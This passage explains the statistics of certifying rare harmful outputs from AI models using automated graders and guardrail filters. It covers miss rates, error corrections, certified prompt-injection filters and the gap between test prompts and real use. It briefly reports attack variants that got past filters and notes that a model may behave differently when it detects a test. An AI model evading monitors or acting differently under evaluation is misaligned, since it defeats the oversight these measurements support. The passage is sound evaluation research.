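Testers can largely solve this problem by having people check the flagged responses. In the example, that means reading about 101 of the 100,000 responses. The work grows quickly with the false-alarm rate. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automated graders that monitor the products of MagicSchool, an educational AI company. Real failures became so rare that even a 1 percent false-alarm rate produced false alarms that far outnumbered them and gave the analysts more than they could handle. The company made its graders more lenient, then tested them on a pool of severe failures to make sure they still caught those.

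### Missed harm

A more lenient grader may miss more harmful responses, and checking only the flagged responses can't uncover them. The table shows how the running example changes if the grader raises no false alarms but misses some harmful responses.

| Sensitivity | Flag rate if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of no flags in 2,995 items | Items without a flag needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10% | 5.0% | 2,995 |
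| 90% | 0.09% | 6.7% | 3,328 |
| 50% | 0.05% | 22.4% | 5,990 |
| 20% | 0.02% | 54.9% | 14,978 |

False alarms can only raise the flag rate, so the flag rate is at least a × p, the sensitivity times the true rate. The tester can therefore divide the upper bound on the flag rate by the sensitivity to get an upper bound on the true rate, without knowing the false-alarm rate. If the sensitivity is 50 percent, a test of 2,995 items with no flags bounds the true rate at 0.2 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

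The tester estimates the grader's sensitivity from a *calibration set* of responses that people have already graded. Suppose the grader flags 90 of 100 known harmful responses. If the tester assigns half of the 5 percent error allowance to this estimate, the lower bound on sensitivity is 82 percent, and certification takes about 4,480 items without a flag. If the calibration set has only ten harmful responses and the grader flags them all, the lower bound is 69 percent, and certification takes about 5,330.

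*Catching One in Five* (2026) studies how graders miss failures by AI agents that carry out transactions. It argues that developers should use the measured miss rate to correct the quality they report, not just print the rate alongside it. The miss rate is hard to measure for rare failures because random samples of responses contain very few harmful examples, so most have to come from weaker models or deliberate attacks.

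### Correcting the estimate

If a tester knows both of the grader's error rates, solving the flag-rate equation for p gives

p = (flag rate − f) / (a − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues combine it with a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the test results and the calibration set. They simulated a grader that recognised 90 percent of correct answers and 70 percent of incorrect ones, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy levels. The corrected intervals contained it about 95 percent of the time at every level tested. Arawjo found that when comparing systems, uncorrected grader scores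 produced too many false differences, while corrected tests kept the rate of false differences near the intended 5 percent.

Lee and colleagues also show that the correction still works when failures are more common in the calibration set than in the test, as long as the grader's two error rates are the same in both. A safety tester could then fill the calibration set with harmful examples. But *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a grader's error rates can depend on what it reads, so they don't generally carry over from one agent to another. A grader that recognises a weak model's blatant failures may miss a stronger model's subtle ones. The paper recommends having people audit a random sample of the agent's own work, but when harm is rare, that sample will again tend to contain too few harmful examples.

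Correcting a grader can also use more human labels than it saves. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of labels for calibration with using them to grade test responses directly. When failures are rare, their condition simplifies: calibration gives the more precise estimate only if

f < a × (2a − 1) × p.

At a sensitivity of 90 percent, calibration beats direct human grading only if the false-alarm rate is below 0.72 times the failure rate, or about 7 in 10,000 for the running example. At a sensitivity of 50 percent or less, it never does. None of the seven graders tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat direct human grading. Their task was to predict which of two answers people prefer, which is probably harder than spotting a clearly dangerous answer, so a safety grader might do better.

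In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turn the correction into a certification test. They convert the tolerated failure rate p0 into a tolerated flag rate, f + (a − f) × p0, then set the passing threshold below that rate to allow for uncertainty in a, f and the flag rate. In simulations with a tolerated failure rate of 25 percent, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels, the test certified good models more often than a test using only the human labels, provided the grader was accurate enough.

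The same method works poorly at a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000. With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the tolerated flag rate is 0.0019, and a model that never produces harm would still be flagged at a rate of 0.0010. To give that model even a 50 percent chance of passing, people would have to label about 3,300 harmless responses just to measure the false-alarm rate. They could instead grade 2,995 test responses themselves, with no correction needed.

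The method also relies on the normal approximation. According to the abstract, it controls false certification in finite samples, but the theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the calibration set gains more harmful examples. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial bounds as a remedy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates the failure rate and both grader error rates together by maximum likelihood, with limits on how inaccurate the grader can be. Such limits can compensate for missing data, but the estimate then depends on whether they are correct.

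### Guarantees for graders and guardrails

Two papers from November 2026 give guarantees for the graders themselves. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) study language models prompted to filter out attacks or leaked information. They look for a prompt that lets through as many harmless messages as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a target.

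The simpler of two methods writes 20 candidate instructions and tests each on attacks that were not used to write it. It calculates an exact binomial upper bound on each candidate's miss rate, dividing a 10 percent error allowance equally among the 20. The second, adaptive method rewrites instructions in response to earlier results, and limits the information the search gets from the certification data so that the guarantee still holds. Both were tested on detecting *prompt injection* (instructions hidden in text to hijack a model) in twelve combinations of model, dataset and target. The simpler method certified an instruction in eight combinations and the adaptive method in all twelve.

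The certification sets contained 140 to 903 attacks or leaks, and the target miss rates were 10, 20 or 30 percent. Jawad and colleagues checked the adaptive method by redrawing one dataset 50 times with a 20 percent target. The method certified an instruction in 49 of the draws, and the miss rate on separate test data was below the target in all 49.

Such a certificate provides the lower bound on the filter's sensitivity needed to interpret a run with no flags. In the two tasks where the filter reads a model's responses, the target was a miss rate of at most 30 percent, which guarantees a sensitivity of at least 70 percent. Certifying a harmful-output rate below 1 in 1,000 would then take 4,279 items without a flag. The error allowances for the certificate and the run add up, so the total chance of false certification could reach 15 percent.

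The guarantee doesn't cover a change in the mix of attacks, or attackers who keep trying. In a separate check of 30 attacks, each tried in up to 100 variants, at most 7 percent had any variant that got past the strictest filter. That is encouraging, but with two successful attacks out of 30, the upper bound on the success rate is about 20 percent.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies fine-tuned graders without setting any data aside. A grader's accuracy on its own training examples is normally a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones, because it may have memorised the training examples. *PAC-Bayes* bounds correct for this by adding a penalty for how much the grader could have learned. Lamb and colleagues measure that as the number of bits needed to describe the changes made by fine-tuning, relative to the number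 of training examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the largest dataset produced changes that took at least 800,000 bits, and the resulting bounds were useless. The most compact method can describe its changes to a grader with 8 billion parameters in 80 bits.

They tested five graders on four datasets with 792 to 300,567 examples. On the largest, BeaverTails, the most compact method certified error rates of at most 16.9 to 22.6 percent, depending on the grader. These limits are useful for a general-purpose filter but far too high to bound rare harm. If a grader is wrong on up to 16.9 percent of responses, the true harmful-output rate can be up to 16.9 percentage points above the flag rate, so even a test with no flags can't rule out a rate that high.

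Even a much lower overall error rate wouldn't show that a grader catches rare harm. If 1 response in 1,000 is harmful, a grader that never flags anything is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. A certificate for rare harm therefore has to bound the miss rate separately, as Jawad and colleagues do. Lamb and colleagues' bound also applies only while the monitored model, its settings and the distribution of prompts stay the same, so a developer who updates the model has to certify the grader again.

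### From test prompts to real use

Even with a perfect grader, the test prompts might not resemble real ones. As Kaur argues, a test with no failures puts no limit on harm from prompts that users often send but the test almost never includes, and adding more test prompts from the same source doesn't help.

An assumption that links the two distributions can provide a limit. If no prompt is more than W times as likely in use as in the test, adding up over the prompts that cause failures gives

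failure rate in use ≤ W × failure rate in the test.

If W is 10, showing that the failure rate in use is below 1 in 1,000 requires bounding the test rate at 1 in 10,000, which takes 29,956 test items with no failures. The bound must also account for prompts that the test could never draw. If 2 percent of real requests are in a language that the test leaves out, the model could fail on all of them, so the bound rises by 2 percentage points.

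Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using both their words and a neural network's representation of their meaning. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning. Between benchmark prompts and real queries, it was 0.057 by words and 0.055 by meaning.

This shows that the two benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but they weren't designed to. Prompts on any narrow subject would be more similar to each other than to general conversation. Kaur also stresses that the comparison gives no information about deliberate attacks. The benchmarks could be close to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check against. An average similarity also doesn't give a value for W, so it can't turn a test bound into a bound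 for real use.

Yu and colleagues suggest a more direct link, multiplying the failure rate in each category of harm by the category's share of real requests. Suppose a clean run on 520 prompts about one type of harm bounds the failure rate at 0.57 percent, and 1 in 1,000 real requests concerns that type. Harmful responses to these requests would then make up at most 1 in 174,000 of all responses. This claim is far stronger than the test supports on its own, and it holds only if the test prompts are representative of real requests in the category and the estimate of their share is correct. Attackers could break the first condition by rephrasing their requests and the second by sending more of them. Any such bound is also weaker if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, because its failure rate on a given prompt then differs between the test and real use.
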